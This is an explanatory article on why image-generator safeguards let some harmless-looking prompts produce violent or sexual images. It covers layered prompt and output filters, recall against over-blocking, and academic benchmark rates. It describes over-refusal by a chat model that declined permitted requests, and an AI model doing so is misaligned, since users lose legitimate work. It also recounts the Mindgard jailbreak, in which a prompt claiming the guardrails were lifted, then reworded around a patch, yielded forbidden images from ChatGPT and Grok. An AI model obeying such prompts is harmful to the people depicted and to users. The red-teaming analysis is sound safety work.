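# Benign-looking prompts that yield harmful images, and the limits of filtering prompts

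## How do image generators decide what to block?

An AI image generator draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators can also change an uploaded picture as the prompt directs. The best-known ones are built into chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

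Companies that offer image generators forbid some kinds of images, such as sexual images of real people without their consent and anything sexual that involves a child. An image counts as violating if a stated grader, which may be a person or another AI model, judges that it breaks the provider's own rules. Companies try to keep such images from users with automatic checks at several points, including a prompt filter that checks the request before the system generates anything and an output check that examines the finished image before the user sees it.

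A polite prompt that mentions nothing sexual or violent sometimes produces an image that violates the generator's rules. Researchers found this with ChatGPT in a 2026 investigation, which the BBC reported and CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* summarised. How this can happen depends largely on what each check examines and when it runs.

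### One request, layer by layer

Examples based on real content rules would be grim, so imagine a provider that forbids pictures of clowns. A parent uploads a photograph of an empty garden and asks to see it decorated for a six-year-old's birthday party, with guests and balloons. The parent doesn't want a clown and hasn't mentioned one.

The provider's system resembles the one in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September of the same year. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its safeguards and the tests it ran. (Images 2.6 followed in November, with a card of its own.)

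In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model that passes requests to the image generator, so a request can be stopped before it reaches the generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier generator inside ChatGPT, describes the chat model as a first line of defence because it is trained to decline some unsafe requests. For Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI describes "upstream refusals", a policy check on the request before the image model receives it. In April this check used safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. By September OpenAI was using a large language model to compare the request with the policy, but the garden party request passes both versions of the check.

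Next the request enters the image system, where OpenAI runs a monitor, a model it has trained to reason about content policies. The monitor checks all the text and every picture on the way to the generator. This second check of the text is useful because the chat model makes the call to the image tool, and the text it sends may differ from what the user typed.

Uploaded pictures bring their own risks. For the 4o generator, OpenAI used a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn to compare every upload with a database of known child sexual abuse images. It reported confirmed matches to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, and banned the accounts. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits of pictures showing realistic-looking children, so a separate classifier estimated whether an upload showed one. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also lists a joint analysis of picture and prompt,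 meant to find malicious edits. Both are analysed together because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can add up to a harmful edit. The garden photograph has nobody in it and the sentence is about balloons, so the request passes this check too.

The model then draws the image, and developers can train it to avoid forbidden content at this step. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn a request for a violating image into a safe picture. On the same test prompts, it drew violating images less than a third as often as the standard mode did. But the parent's prompt contains no forbidden request to transform. It also doesn't specify who the guests are, what they are wearing or who is entertaining the children, so the model has to fill in those details and might add a clown beside the cake.

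The output monitor examines the finished picture, and the system withholds it if it breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on the company's video generator, presents output blocking as a safeguard "in the event that our input blocks have been circumvented". In the parent's case, nobody circumvented anything. The earlier checks worked correctly on the material they had, but the clown first appeared in the finished picture, so the output check was the first that could catch it.

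Google seems to use a similar arrangement, though it publishes less about it. Google Cloud documents one signal for a blocked prompt and others for a blocked image, and its table of error codes shows whether the filter acted on the prompt or the output. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter blocks a response, the system empties the response and gives the model no feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for an image model from February, lists several safety measures in training and then "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", but does not give the order in which the filters run.

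### Word lists, classifiers and models that reason about rules

The simplest check searches the prompt for forbidden words and blocks the request if it finds one. A list with "clown" on it stops a request to draw a clown. If it also matches parts of words, it stops a request for a clownfish on a coral reef. It does not stop a request for a birthday party, even if the resulting image would include a clown. Lists are fast and take little computing power, and anyone can see why a given prompt failed. Comparing uploads with known abuse images has a similar strength and weakness, because it finds what somebody has already catalogued. OpenAI mentions tuning its "blocklists" after red-teaming Sora 2 (testing the system by trying to make it break its own rules, so that the developer can close the gaps), but it names no such list among the layers of Images 2.0 or 2.5.

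To train a classifier, people label a large number of prompts or pictures as permitted or forbidden, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier then gives each new item a score, roughly the probability that it is harmful. The provider picks a threshold above which the system blocks the item, so the same classifier can be strict in one product and lax in another. Google's content filters assign one such score for each category of harm. For Imagen, another of Google's image generators, the company blocks results that exceed set scores, and business customers can ask for permission to change a threshold, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. OpenAI applied extra thresholds in Sora 2 for users it believed to be under 18.

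Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download from August 2022, included an early output check called a safety checker. It converted each finished picture into a list of numbers, compared that list with stored lists for a fixed set of sexual concepts, and replaced the picture with a black image if any of them was too close. The set did not include violence, and people who ran the model on their own computers could switch the checker off.

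OpenAI's newer layers use models that reason about whether rules written in ordinary language apply to a request or an image. This helps with rules that depend on context, as many of OpenAI's do. For the 4o generator, OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional pictures while trying to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in certain contexts, and it allowed hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. A word list cannot apply such rules, and a classifier that returns only a score will probably struggle with borderline cases. A reasoning model can take the context into account, but it needs more computation for each request and can still get the answer wrong.

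The distinction between classifiers and reasoning models is blurry. OpenAI trained its monitor specially for policy work and calls it a "safety reasoning model", but also uses the term "safety classifier" when describing improvements to it.

### Recall and over-blocking

A check can miss a request that leads to a banned image, or block one that doesn't. For example, the provider that bans clowns might receive 100 requests, ten of which would produce a clown if the system let them run. Suppose its check blocks twelve requests: eight of those ten, and four of the ninety harmless ones, including the one for a clownfish.

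Recall is the share of violating images or requests that a check catches, here eight out of ten, or 80%. Over-blocking is the refusal of requests or images that break no rule, here four out of ninety, or about 4%. If the provider lowers the threshold, the check might catch nine of the ten clowns and refuse fifteen of the ninety harmless requests, which would raise recall to 90% and over-blocking to about 17%. Recall is hard to interpret without the over-blocking rate, because a check that blocks every request has a recall of 100%.

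Companies also report the share of all requests that end safely, which is easy to confuse with recall. In the first version of the example, two clowns get through in 100 requests, so 98% of requests end without a clown, while recall is still 80%. OpenAI published both figures for the standard mode of Images 2.0. In the same test, the prompt and image layers had a combined recall of 96.1%, and 99.1% of outcomes were safe. Recall covers only the violating images, while the safe-outcome figure also counts test prompts that never produced one.

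Both depend on who decides what counts as violating. For that test, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements on each image. If the grader wrongly passed an image, that image was left out of the recall calculation, so missing it did not lower any layer's score.

The 4o card shows that blocking more harmful images can mean refusing more legitimate requests. OpenAI ran its safeguards on thousands of conversations from human red-teamers, once with only the prompt and output checks and once with the chat model's refusals as well. The refusals raised the score for avoiding violating output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 94.1% to 85.6%, which is a bad trade-off if most users are harmless. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the refusals barely changed either score. The first rose from 92.9% to 93.2%, and the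 second fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. The chat model apparently refused legitimate requests mainly when they resembled what red-teamers write.

OpenAI deliberately accepted some over-blocking in its check for children in uploaded photographs by telling the classifier's developers, in effect, to count doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children and 78% of the photorealistic adults, and about one in five of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children were something else. With edits of children's photographs off limits, the system will have refused harmless edits to photographs of some young-looking adults. Most people would accept that trade-off for this category of harm, but it is less obviously right for a category such as cartoon violence. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking even 1% would mean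 40 million wrong refusals.

OpenAI published over-refusal scores alongside its safety scores for 4o and Sora 2. Its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give detailed results for images that violate policy but no overall figure for over-blocking, so outsiders cannot tell from these cards how much of any safety gain came from refusing more harmless requests.

### Accidental, open-ended and disguised requests

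The parent's garden party is an accidental request: an ordinary request whose author wants nothing harmful and gets a harmful image.

An open-ended request doesn't specify a subject, so the model can introduce harmful content that the prompt never mentioned. Under the clown ban, someone might ask the generator to draw anything and get a clown. That person may have had no expectations, or may have been curious whether a clown would appear.

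A disguised request is a neutrally worded prompt from someone who wants a forbidden picture. This person knows about the ban and asks for a circus entertainer, hoping the model will draw the banned subject.

"Benign-looking" describes the wording of all these prompts, not the writer's intent. A prompt filter receives the words but has no direct access to the intent, and people who want different things can write the same sentence. Someone who asks for a circus entertainer may well be picturing an acrobat. Intent still matters for choosing a remedy. The parent needs protection from the picture but would be baffled by a refusal to decorate a garden, so withholding the one bad image and drawing another would serve them much better. The person who wanted a clown all along may respond to a blocked image by rewording the prompt.

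If a system receives a plain request for a clown and draws one, it has failed in a different way, because the prompt contained everything the filter needed. Either the provider's rule was looser than outsiders supposed, or the check did not apply it. Published tests do not always separate this failure from the others. OpenAI designed its test prompts for Images 2.0 and 2.5 to produce violating images, and it breaks down the 2.5 results by type of harm but not by whether the wording was explicit or neutral. It also warns that the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. High recall on these prompts is good evidence of how the system handles people seeking forbidden images, but much weaker evidence of how it handles ordinary users, such as a parent planning a party.

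## What happened in the ChatGPT and Grok cases of mid-2026?

In the spring of 2026 people began sharing an open-ended prompt that named no subject and made ChatGPT produce uncanny pictures. Lisa Imperatrice of the French technology site Numerama (2026) says it appeared on X in May, a few weeks after OpenAI released Images 2.0. People mostly treated it as a joke.

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, began examining the prompt in early May. Its researcher Jim Nightingale found that a slightly altered version produced graphic violence and sexual imagery. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that the BBC saw how the altered prompt worked on GPT-5.4, then the ChatGPT model, and withheld the exact wording. Withholding it was sensible because small variations of the prompt continued to work.

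The pictures included a man with a severe head injury, a young woman covered in blood, and a frightened woman tied up in a dirty room, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*. Others contained nudity. All the people in them were AI-generated adults. Nightingale said some left him "shaken, and in tears".

OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to generate erotica, scenes of non-consensual sexual activity or extreme gore, with exceptions for settings such as science, history, news and art. Mindgard judged that the pictures broke OpenAI's rules, and BBC journalists also reviewed examples. OpenAI later decided to add safeguards, which suggests that it did not want ChatGPT to produce such pictures.

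### OpenAI's response

Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated message. Its researchers later noticed what they thought was an attempt to block the prompt, and they got past it with minor changes.

When the BBC asked OpenAI about the finding in June, the company responded that it had looked into the trend and added "safeguards against this type of prompt". OpenAI was still monitoring the issue, it told the BBC, and used automated systems and human review to find and block harmful material. Mindgard replied that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images.

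Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, described a follow-up audit in which a minor variation of the prompt brought the behaviour back. The company said it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, and guessed that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's underlying tendencies.

That guess is plausible, and OpenAI's statement refers to a type of prompt, which sounds like a change to the prompt filter. But Mindgard was looking at the system from outside. A crude filter that recognised only the known wording would let variations through. A much better filter that stopped nearly all of them would also let some through if Mindgard tried enough. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how many variations the filter blocked.

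Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, was not involved in the research. She called the task facing AI companies "mountainous" and compared it to a game of cat and mouse, because people respond to better protections by looking for new ways round them. "Models do not understand intent," she told the BBC. "They do not understand context." The British government's technology department said that safeguards were improving but that more work was needed.

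Chowdhury's point about intent applies well to the prompt filter but explains less about why the images reached the user. Context can matter for gore, as OpenAI's exceptions for news and art show, but an image check can detect a bloodied body in a photorealistic picture without much information about the user's intentions.

Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) points out that none of the layers OpenAI had described for Images 2.0 stopped Mindgard's prompt. The prompt filter let the request through, the model drew the picture, and the output check either passed it or did not run. Neither company has published enough to show which.

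ChatGPT gave one of the pictures the title "Grim crime scene aftermath", IBTimes UK reports. This makes the miss at the output stage look worse, because some part of the system had produced a fair description of the picture and the user still received the picture.

### The same prompt on Grok

Mindgard also tried the prompt on other companies' models. On 11 June it found that Grok would produce sexual and violent images too. It wrote to xAI's safety address the next day and got an automated response. It published the finding about a month later.

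Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* provides a partial check on this. (A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets an AI system to ignore its safeguards.) Mindgard showed Axios a video of the prompt working on Grok over the preceding weekend. But when Axios reviewed the prompt and tried it, Grok repeatedly refused to generate an image. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

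The company behind Grok, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment. Its terms of service warn users about sexual or violent output, for example if they "input suggestive or coarse language". The warning presents such output mainly as a result of what users type or which features they turn on. This fits less well with Mindgard's description of nude women and bloody body parts appearing with little or no instruction.

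According to Mindgard, ChatGPT's violent images resembled leaked crime-scene photographs, while Grok's were closer to a horror film. Mindgard said Grok's sexual images looked like professional studio work, while ChatGPT's looked amateur and more degrading. Axios also thought Grok's images were more stylised. Peter Garraghan, who founded Mindgard and is a professor of computing at Lancaster University, suggested that the difference could come from the models' training material.

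Garraghan also told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make fake images of a real person, but Axios does not report that Mindgard tested this on Grok. In February, Mindgard had used a separate method to get nude deepfakes of public figures from ChatGPT.

### Was the prompt innocent?

Garraghan told the BBC that the altered prompt was "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction". His main concern was that the model produced violent and sexual content when the prompt specified neither.

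The prompt sounds less innocent in Mindgard's July post. The company repeats that it never requested the subject matter, but adds that its wording included claims that the guardrails "had been lifted" and that the model could generate without restriction. Malwarebytes' summary of Mindgard's June post suggests that the prompt also hinted at how graphic the picture should be.

In online discussions of Mindgard's finding, critics argued that a person given such a prompt would also picture something dark, so the model was doing roughly what the prompt implied. Similarly, if a user told the generator with the clown ban that the ban was over and it could draw whatever it liked, a clown would be unsurprising, even though the prompt didn't ask for one. Some critics dismissed the finding as marketing.

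The critics are right about the cue. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safety systems, and a prompt that announces the end of all restrictions looks like such an attempt, whatever picture results. Unlike the request from the parent planning a garden party, its wording contained something the prompt filter could catch. To that extent, Mindgard's case resembles an ordinary failure to enforce a rule.

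But the cue doesn't account for everything in the pictures. A model with no restrictions could draw a landscape, or break a rule that has nothing to do with injured women. If the same prompt reliably leads to realistic crime scenes in one system and stylised horror in the other, as the comparison between ChatGPT and Grok suggests, the prompt alone cannot explain the difference. The wording seems to have pushed both models towards forbidden material, but the kind of material seems to have depended on the model. Mindgard chose which images to show and described the contrast in general terms, which weakens this evidence.

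In June, a reporter for Android Authority (2026) tried the viral prompt without Mindgard's changes. ChatGPT first replied, correctly, that it could not do what the prompt asked. It produced strange and sometimes disgusting pictures only after the reporter tried a different approach. Google's Gemini accepted the original prompt and made a series of random images, most of them weird but fairly harmless. The third "seemed to border on the illegal", and the site chose not to publish it.

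This is the closest the episode came to a harmful image from a prompt that nobody had altered to provoke one. But it is a single image, and the reporter did not describe it, so readers cannot check the judgement. The viral prompt was also peculiar, and someone with an ordinary request, such as decorations for a child's birthday party, would not type it by chance.

The viral prompt was an open-ended request. Mindgard's version is also better described as open-ended than innocent-looking, because it left the subject open but its wording was not neutral, and Mindgard was looking for a failure. Neither version was an accidental request like the garden-party one. The people most likely to be unpleasantly surprised were probably those who copied the joke from social media, since they could easily overlook a changed word or two.

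### How often did it work?

Mindgard has not published how many attempts it made on ChatGPT or Grok, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate. Reporters did keep count in an earlier test of Grok, cited by Malwarebytes, and recorded sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts.

The disagreement over Grok is hard to interpret without a count of attempts. Suppose the prompt worked once in every 20 attempts on average, with each attempt independent. A journalist who tried it five times would have about a 77% chance of seeing only refusals, while a researcher who tried it 50 times would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one violating image. Both could give honest reports. xAI might also have changed something between Mindgard's video and Axios's test, or the two might have used different settings. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

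A low success rate would still matter for a product with many users, particularly if a determined person could keep trying. But it would suggest that the checks usually work and occasionally fail, whereas a prompt that worked every time would suggest a gap that the checks don't cover.

In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, recall was 96.1%, so about four in every 100 violating images got through. The test used different prompts, so the figure can't be applied to Mindgard's. Still, a patient tester could collect a fair number of horrible pictures from a system that was performing exactly as OpenAI had measured. Mindgard's gallery proves that such images got past several layers of safeguards, but it is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

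Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the result. Its July post advises organisations to get independent red-teaming, which Mindgard sells, and invites readers who are about to launch an AI product to get in touch. There is little reason to think it invented the ChatGPT images, since the BBC saw how the prompt worked and OpenAI responded with new safeguards. The evidence for Grok is thinner because it rests on Mindgard's account and a video. In both cases, the commercial interest is a better reason to be careful with claims that depend on Mindgard's choice of examples than to suspect fabrication. One such claim is that ChatGPT "showed a preference for" degrading and abusive images. To show how often ChatGPT produced them, Mindgard would also have to publish the harmless images and the refusals.

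## How often do harmless-sounding requests produce harmful images?

Unlike Mindgard, academic researchers have published how many attempts they made. The rates of harmful output they report range from about 1% of images to more than 80% of prompts.

Most of that spread comes from the choice of prompts. Descriptions of everyday scenes rarely produce a harmful image. The high figures come from prompts written or selected because they tend to produce one. Most of the tests also used models that anyone can download, with no safety filters running, so the images may be worse than what a user of ChatGPT or Gemini sees.

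### Real prompts with bad results

The best-known set of test prompts is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, took its 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a website that stores users' Stable Diffusion prompts with the resulting images. They searched Lexica for 26 words and phrases related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each, they took the prompts behind the top 250 images.

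Lexica's search compares the search phrase with the pictures, not with the prompts, so an innocently worded prompt could enter I2P if its picture looked violent. A tool that scores text for toxicity rated only 1.5% of I2P's prompts as toxic. Its scores were weakly related to how often a prompt led to inappropriate images.

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They checked the images with Q16, a classifier for many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet, a classifier for nudity. At least one classifier flagged 39% of the images. The rate was 34% for harassment and for illegal activity, and 52% for shocking images.

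Some of those flags were false alarms, because Q16 tends to flag borderline images. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at roughly 9%. If the classifiers flagged 9% of the harmless images and missed none of the harmful ones, about 33% of all the images were harmful.

The 1.5% figure understates how many I2P prompts imply inappropriate material, because a toxicity score measures abusive language and people can request a forbidden image politely. I2P contains prompts that clearly imply such material as well as prompts that never mention it, so 39% is the rate for both kinds combined.

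The failures were also spread unevenly across the prompts. The researchers estimated that in a set of 25 prompts, the worst one could be expected to produce inappropriate images 96% of the time.

### Prompts that people wrote to look safe

The Adversarial Nibbler challenge invited the public to find safe-looking prompts that gave unsafe images. *DataPerf* (2022), which announced the challenge, said it targeted both benign prompts with unexpected unsafe results and "subversive" prompts whose writers expect such results. These correspond closely to accidental and disguised requests.

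In the first round of *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), which ran from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt. Each prompt produced up to twelve images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Participants could submit any harmful image they found, along with its prompt. Five trained raters then judged each of the 1,518 submissions.

For 657 submissions, both an automatic text filter and most of the raters classified the prompt as safe. The raters judged 64.1% of the images from those prompts to be unsafe. Participants had already picked out every one of these images as harmful, often from a dozen, so the 64.1% is how often the raters agreed with them, not how often a safe-looking prompt produces a harmful image.

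Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240, or roughly one in ten, which gives a better idea of how hard the task was. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary users, because participants were looking for failures and saw several images per attempt. One enthusiast tried more than 7,000 prompts, so the total also depends heavily on that person's skill and patience.

Participants said they had used no particular technique in about half of the submissions. At least three of the five raters agreed with that description for 342 submissions. People might type such prompts without expecting a harmful image, but nobody knows how often they do.

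The filter passed another 504 submissions whose prompts were not judged safe by a majority of the raters. Of those submissions' images, 86.7% were unsafe.

### Everyday captions and engineered prompts

*ART* (Li and colleagues, 2024), a study on protecting people who use image generators normally, provides the clearest comparison between ordinary prompts and troublesome ones. Its baseline was 255 random captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, mostly of everyday scenes. Four text detectors screened the captions and passed 248 of them.

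The team ran each remaining caption five times on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked the images with six detectors. A caption counted as a failure if any detector flagged any of its images. Sixteen captions (6.45%) failed.

The rate per image was much lower. The six detectors raised 24 flags across 1,240 images, and more than one detector may have flagged the same image. The number of flagged images was therefore between 16 and 24, or 1.3% to 1.9% of the total. Li and colleagues attribute these flags mainly to oversensitive detectors, so the share of images that would bother a person may have been lower still.

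They then built an automated system that revised prompts to make harmful images more likely while keeping the wording safe. Among the prompts that passed the text detectors, between 59% and 78% produced at least one flagged image in five attempts, depending on the type of harm. The generator, the detectors and the number of attempts were the same as for the captions, so changing the prompts alone raised the rate about tenfold.

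Li and colleagues also obtained harmful images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, two commercial generators with filters. They presented these results as case studies and did not report a success rate.

### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a similar problem in Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that people were already using and that relied on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, that the product "generates images that add harmful content despite a benign request" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

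Jones also wrote that DALL-E 3 tended to include sexually objectifying images of women even when the prompt was "completely benign", Quartz reported. OpenAI had said in October 2023 that the model sometimes produced unsolicited "suggestive or borderline racy content".

*Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the site's own tests also produced offensive images, so Jones's results were probably not just bad luck. But neither these reports nor the quoted parts of his letter give the number of harmless images, so they can't show how common the problem was.

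In a later study, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters found images of women from neutral prompts less sexualised than images from other prompts. This doesn't rule out neutral prompts sometimes producing sexualised images, but it suggests that Jones's observation may not apply equally to every model.

### Do newer models do better?

The 39% from 2022 no longer describes open models in general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 3,270 of the I2P prompts on eight open models for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, with one image per prompt. They used one classifier for pornography and Q16 for the other harms. The classifiers flagged 33.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23.1% from FLUX. For two models from 2025, they flagged 22.4% from HiDream and 57.4% from Janus-Pro. The average across the eight models was 32.0%.

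Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 6,432 prompts, on which newer models usually did worse. With one image per prompt and a similar pair of classifiers, the rate of harmful images was 69.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 76.5% for HiDream. In their main test, a prompt counted as a failure if either of two images showed the intended harm, and average failure rates ranged from 77% for PixArt to 92% for Stable Diffusion 3.

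These prompts do not sound harmless, because the researchers used language models to rewrite them so that the risky content was clear. A keyword list matched 93% of them. The results mostly show that the image models draw what people ask for.

This may explain why the two sets of prompts give conflicting results. A model that follows instructions closely will be better at drawing a harmful scene when the prompt describes one, but it may also add less of its own when the prompt is vague. Zhang and colleagues argue that prompts in older sets such as I2P produce risky images mainly because of ambiguity and chance. If so, a model that follows instructions more closely could produce more harmful images for people who want them and fewer for people who don't.

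The most recent figure for plainly safe prompts is about 1%. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one model on collections containing different shares of unsafe images. They tested each version on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, and used automated classifiers to judge the results. Every version produced unsafe images for about 1% of the safe prompts. Across all 10,000 prompts, the rate for the main versions ranged from 16.6% to 26.4%, which implies about 18% to 29% for the adversarial prompts alone.

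The 1% is close to the per-image rate for Li and colleagues' captions, even though the models and classifiers were different. That makes it a reasonable rough estimate for open models without filters. But 1% of 1,000 prompts is only about ten images, so a few classifier mistakes could account for much of the total. Friedrich and colleagues trained these models for an experiment, so we can't infer the rate for the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok from their result.

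The same researchers found that, across 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. However, nine-tenths of the test prompts were adversarial, so the share may not have changed for ordinary requests.

We learn even less about those people from tests whose prompts ask for harmful content directly. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people judge 1,500 images from five open models, and found harmful content in 89.2% of the images from prompts for gore and 47.6% of those from sexual prompts.

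### How selecting prompts raises the rate

Suppose the provider that bans clowns collects 1,000 ordinary requests for party pictures. For 980 of them, the generator puts a clown in 1% of its images. The other 20 mention a detail, such as a striped tent, that makes the generator add a clown half the time. If the provider runs all 1,000 requests, about 2% of the images will contain a clown.

Now a researcher runs each request once and keeps those that produced a clown. This leaves about 20 requests, roughly ten from each group. When she runs them again, about 26% of the images contain a clown, even though the generator has not changed.

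Another, stricter researcher runs each request five times and keeps it only if at least four of the images contain a clown. About four requests pass, almost certainly all with striped tents, and 50% of new images from them contain a clown.

The 26% and 50% rates are accurate for the selected requests, but a parent who makes an ordinary request faces a risk of about 2%. The selected requests still help the provider find out about the tents and test a fix without generating thousands of harmless party images.

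Published benchmarks vary in how strictly they select prompts. I2P contains prompts chosen because their earlier images resembled harmful concepts. Zhang and colleagues discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended harm on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. According to *InGuard* (2026), the Six-CD benchmark keeps a prompt only if at least four of five images are unsafe.

Researchers also reuse prompts that others have selected. For the Nibbler challenge, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting picked more than 1,000 candidate prompts from existing benchmarks (*Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, 2023). *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) combines 1,184 prompts that four earlier studies chose to elicit unsafe content, and uses them to generate 82,880 images with seven models. The large number of images makes the measured rates more precise without making the prompts more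 typical.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A second generator might add clowns to 2% of party pictures overall, but in response to bunting instead of tents. It would look far safer than the original on the first researcher's 20 requests, although parents would see just as many clowns. I2P came from Stable Diffusion's own output, so selection may explain some of the apparent improvement in newer models.

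That explanation is probably incomplete, because models share some weaknesses. Li and colleagues tried 255 Nibbler prompts, which people had found with older models, on FLUX. Of the 197 that passed the text detectors, 61% produced at least one flagged image in five attempts.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

That 61% looks like a confirmation of the 64% from the Nibbler raters, but the two figures measure different things. One is the share of prompts that failed at least once in five new attempts, according to software. The other is the share of images already picked as harmful that human raters also considered unsafe. The other headline rates differ in similar ways:

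| Prompts | Generator | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe test prompts (2026) | Models trained for the experiment | Unsafe images | About 1% |
| Everyday photo captions | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Prompts with a flagged image among five | 6% |
| I2P | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flagged images | 39% |
| Safe-looking Nibbler submissions | DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion versions | Submitted images that raters judged unsafe | 64% |
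| Engineered safe prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Prompts with a flagged image among five | 59–78% |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, clearly risky | Eight open models | Prompts with a risky image among two | 77–92% |

An average of these rates would mostly reflect how many studies of each kind researchers had happened to publish.

The chance that a prompt produces a harmful image depends heavily on how many images are generated. If each image independently has a 2% chance of containing a clown, five images have about a 10% chance of including at least one with a clown. With twelve images, as in the Nibbler challenge, the chance is about 22%.

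The classifiers used to judge images also differ in what they detect. When Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers on images from their benchmark, Q16 recognised 88.5% of the bloody images but only 10.5% of the explicitly pornographic ones. A detector built for sexual content recognised 97.8% of the pornographic images and 2.2% of the bloody ones. A study that used only one of them could report that a model was safe when it had produced harmful images of the kind that classifier misses. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) lists three alternative image judges for its tests, so even one study's rate can depend on which judge it uses.

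Human raters also disagree about which images are harmful. Nibbler participants said that 407 of their images showed stereotypes or bias, but at least three of the five raters agreed on only three of them. Participants reported sexual content in 821 images, and at least three raters agreed on 769. Because agreement varies so much by type of harm, a rate that includes stereotypes is hard to compare with one for nudity.

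Some widely cited figures are counts rather than rates. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. This count includes images that users deliberately requested, and it is given without the total number of images Grok made, so we can't use it to work out the risk from a harmless request.

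### The missing rate for ordinary traffic

None of these measurements comes from a representative sample of requests to a live service. I2P contains real users' prompts, but its creators searched for the ones with bad results. COCO captions describe ordinary scenes in existing photographs, while people using an image generator may be more interested in imaginary ones.

OpenAI's adversarial tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't measure how often users' harmless requests produce violating images. Its more realistic test of the 4o generator comes closer, but it only gives scores on a chosen test set.

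A provider could measure that share by drawing a random sample of live requests, excluding those that asked for forbidden content, and having people judge the images produced by the rest. The sample would have to be large, because if one image in 10,000 broke the rules, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

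## Where does harmful content come from if nobody asked for it?

Harmful content can come from details that a prompt leaves open, as the clown did at the garden party. Researchers have shown some other sources by experiment but have only inferred the rest.

### How a generator fills in a scene

Most generators that researchers have tested are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Another part of the system starts from random visual noise and uses those numbers to remove a little at a time until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a harmless image five times and a harmful one the sixth.

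The model learned to remove noise by training on a huge number of captioned pictures. If the prompt doesn't specify a detail, the image tends to match what was common in training pictures with similar captions.

The chance of a violating image is therefore a sum over the ways of completing the scene:

P(violating image) = Σ P(scene, given the prompt) × P(violating, given the scene)

For the garden party and the provider that bans clowns, the invented numbers might look like this:

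| Scene | Chance of this scene | Share of such scenes with a clown | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests only | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Guests and an entertainer | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| A circus theme | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The total chance of a clown is 1%. Suppose the parent also asks for a striped tent, which raises the chance of a circus theme to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the other scenes. The chance of a clown rises to 45.5%, although the prompt still doesn't mention one and the model hasn't changed.

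Clowns could cause this problem even if they were very rare in the training pictures overall, as long as they were common in pictures of striped tents. The overall percentage of harmful training pictures can therefore be misleading.

### What the training pictures contain

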